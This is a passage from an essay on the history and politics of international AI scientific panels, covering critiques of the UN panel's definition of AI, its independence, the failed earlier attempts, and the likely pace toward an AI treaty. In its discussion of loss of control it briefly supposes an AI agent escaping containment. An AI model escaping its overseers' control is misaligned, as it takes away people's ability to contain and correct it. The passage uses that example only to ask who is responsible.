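In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the UN panel's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio thinks the members were trying to be neutral but made a political choice that governments may copy into their policies. The criticism has some force for loss of control, because "the agent escaped" and "the company failed to contain it" suggest different remedies. But Salvaggio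 concedes that elsewhere the panel traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and the September brief began with a human failure.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He adds that institutions lose their authority when they fail to balance the two, a worry familiar from the IPCC. The UN panel's independence should help its credibility, but it may reduce the panel's influence if Agrawala was right that governments trusted the IPCC because their own officials took part.

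### What this implies for the years before 2010

Governments asked for an assessment of loss of control without waiting for experts to agree that it was likely, or even plausible. A lack of agreement therefore cannot by itself explain why no panel existed in 1973 or 1988.

Even if experts must agree that AI risk is worth studying before governments create a panel, that agreement does not seem to be enough. It existed in 2023, but it also nearly existed in 2009, when the AAAI's panel recommended some research and no government responded.

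By 2023, officials could also see for themselves what AI systems did by typing in a question, and some of the field's most honoured researchers and the heads of its leading companies were saying publicly that the danger was real. Before 2010, officials had seen a chess champion lose to a computer, and Minsky had described his worries in the epilogue of a novel.

The years between 2015 and 2023 give limited evidence of what mattered in the founding of the AI panels. Leading researchers had signed a letter and machines could recognise faces, yet no government commissioned a report on loss of control. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI and concentrated on responsible use, data, jobs and innovation. Governments were therefore willing to create an expert body on AI before ChatGPT, but they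 assigned it subjects their ministries already cared about. A panel founded in 1988 would probably have had a similar mandate.

We can't tell from this history whether the machines or the eminent researchers mattered more, because by Selman's account the machines changed the researchers' minds. By Fearon's rule, one founding and two possible causes leave 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 degrees of freedom. Counting the UN panel as another case raises the figure only to −1, and it is hardly a separate case, since it shares a chair with the report before it. A panel founded after the alarm also can't show what one founded before it would have done. A committee that spent the 1990s collecting odd results from learning programs might have persuaded some researchers sooner, or its sponsors might have lost interest and closed it.

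It is also too early to judge the AI panels' effects. The UN panel will inform the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. The climate treaty came 43 months after the IPCC first met, and at that pace a treaty on AI would not come until October 2029.
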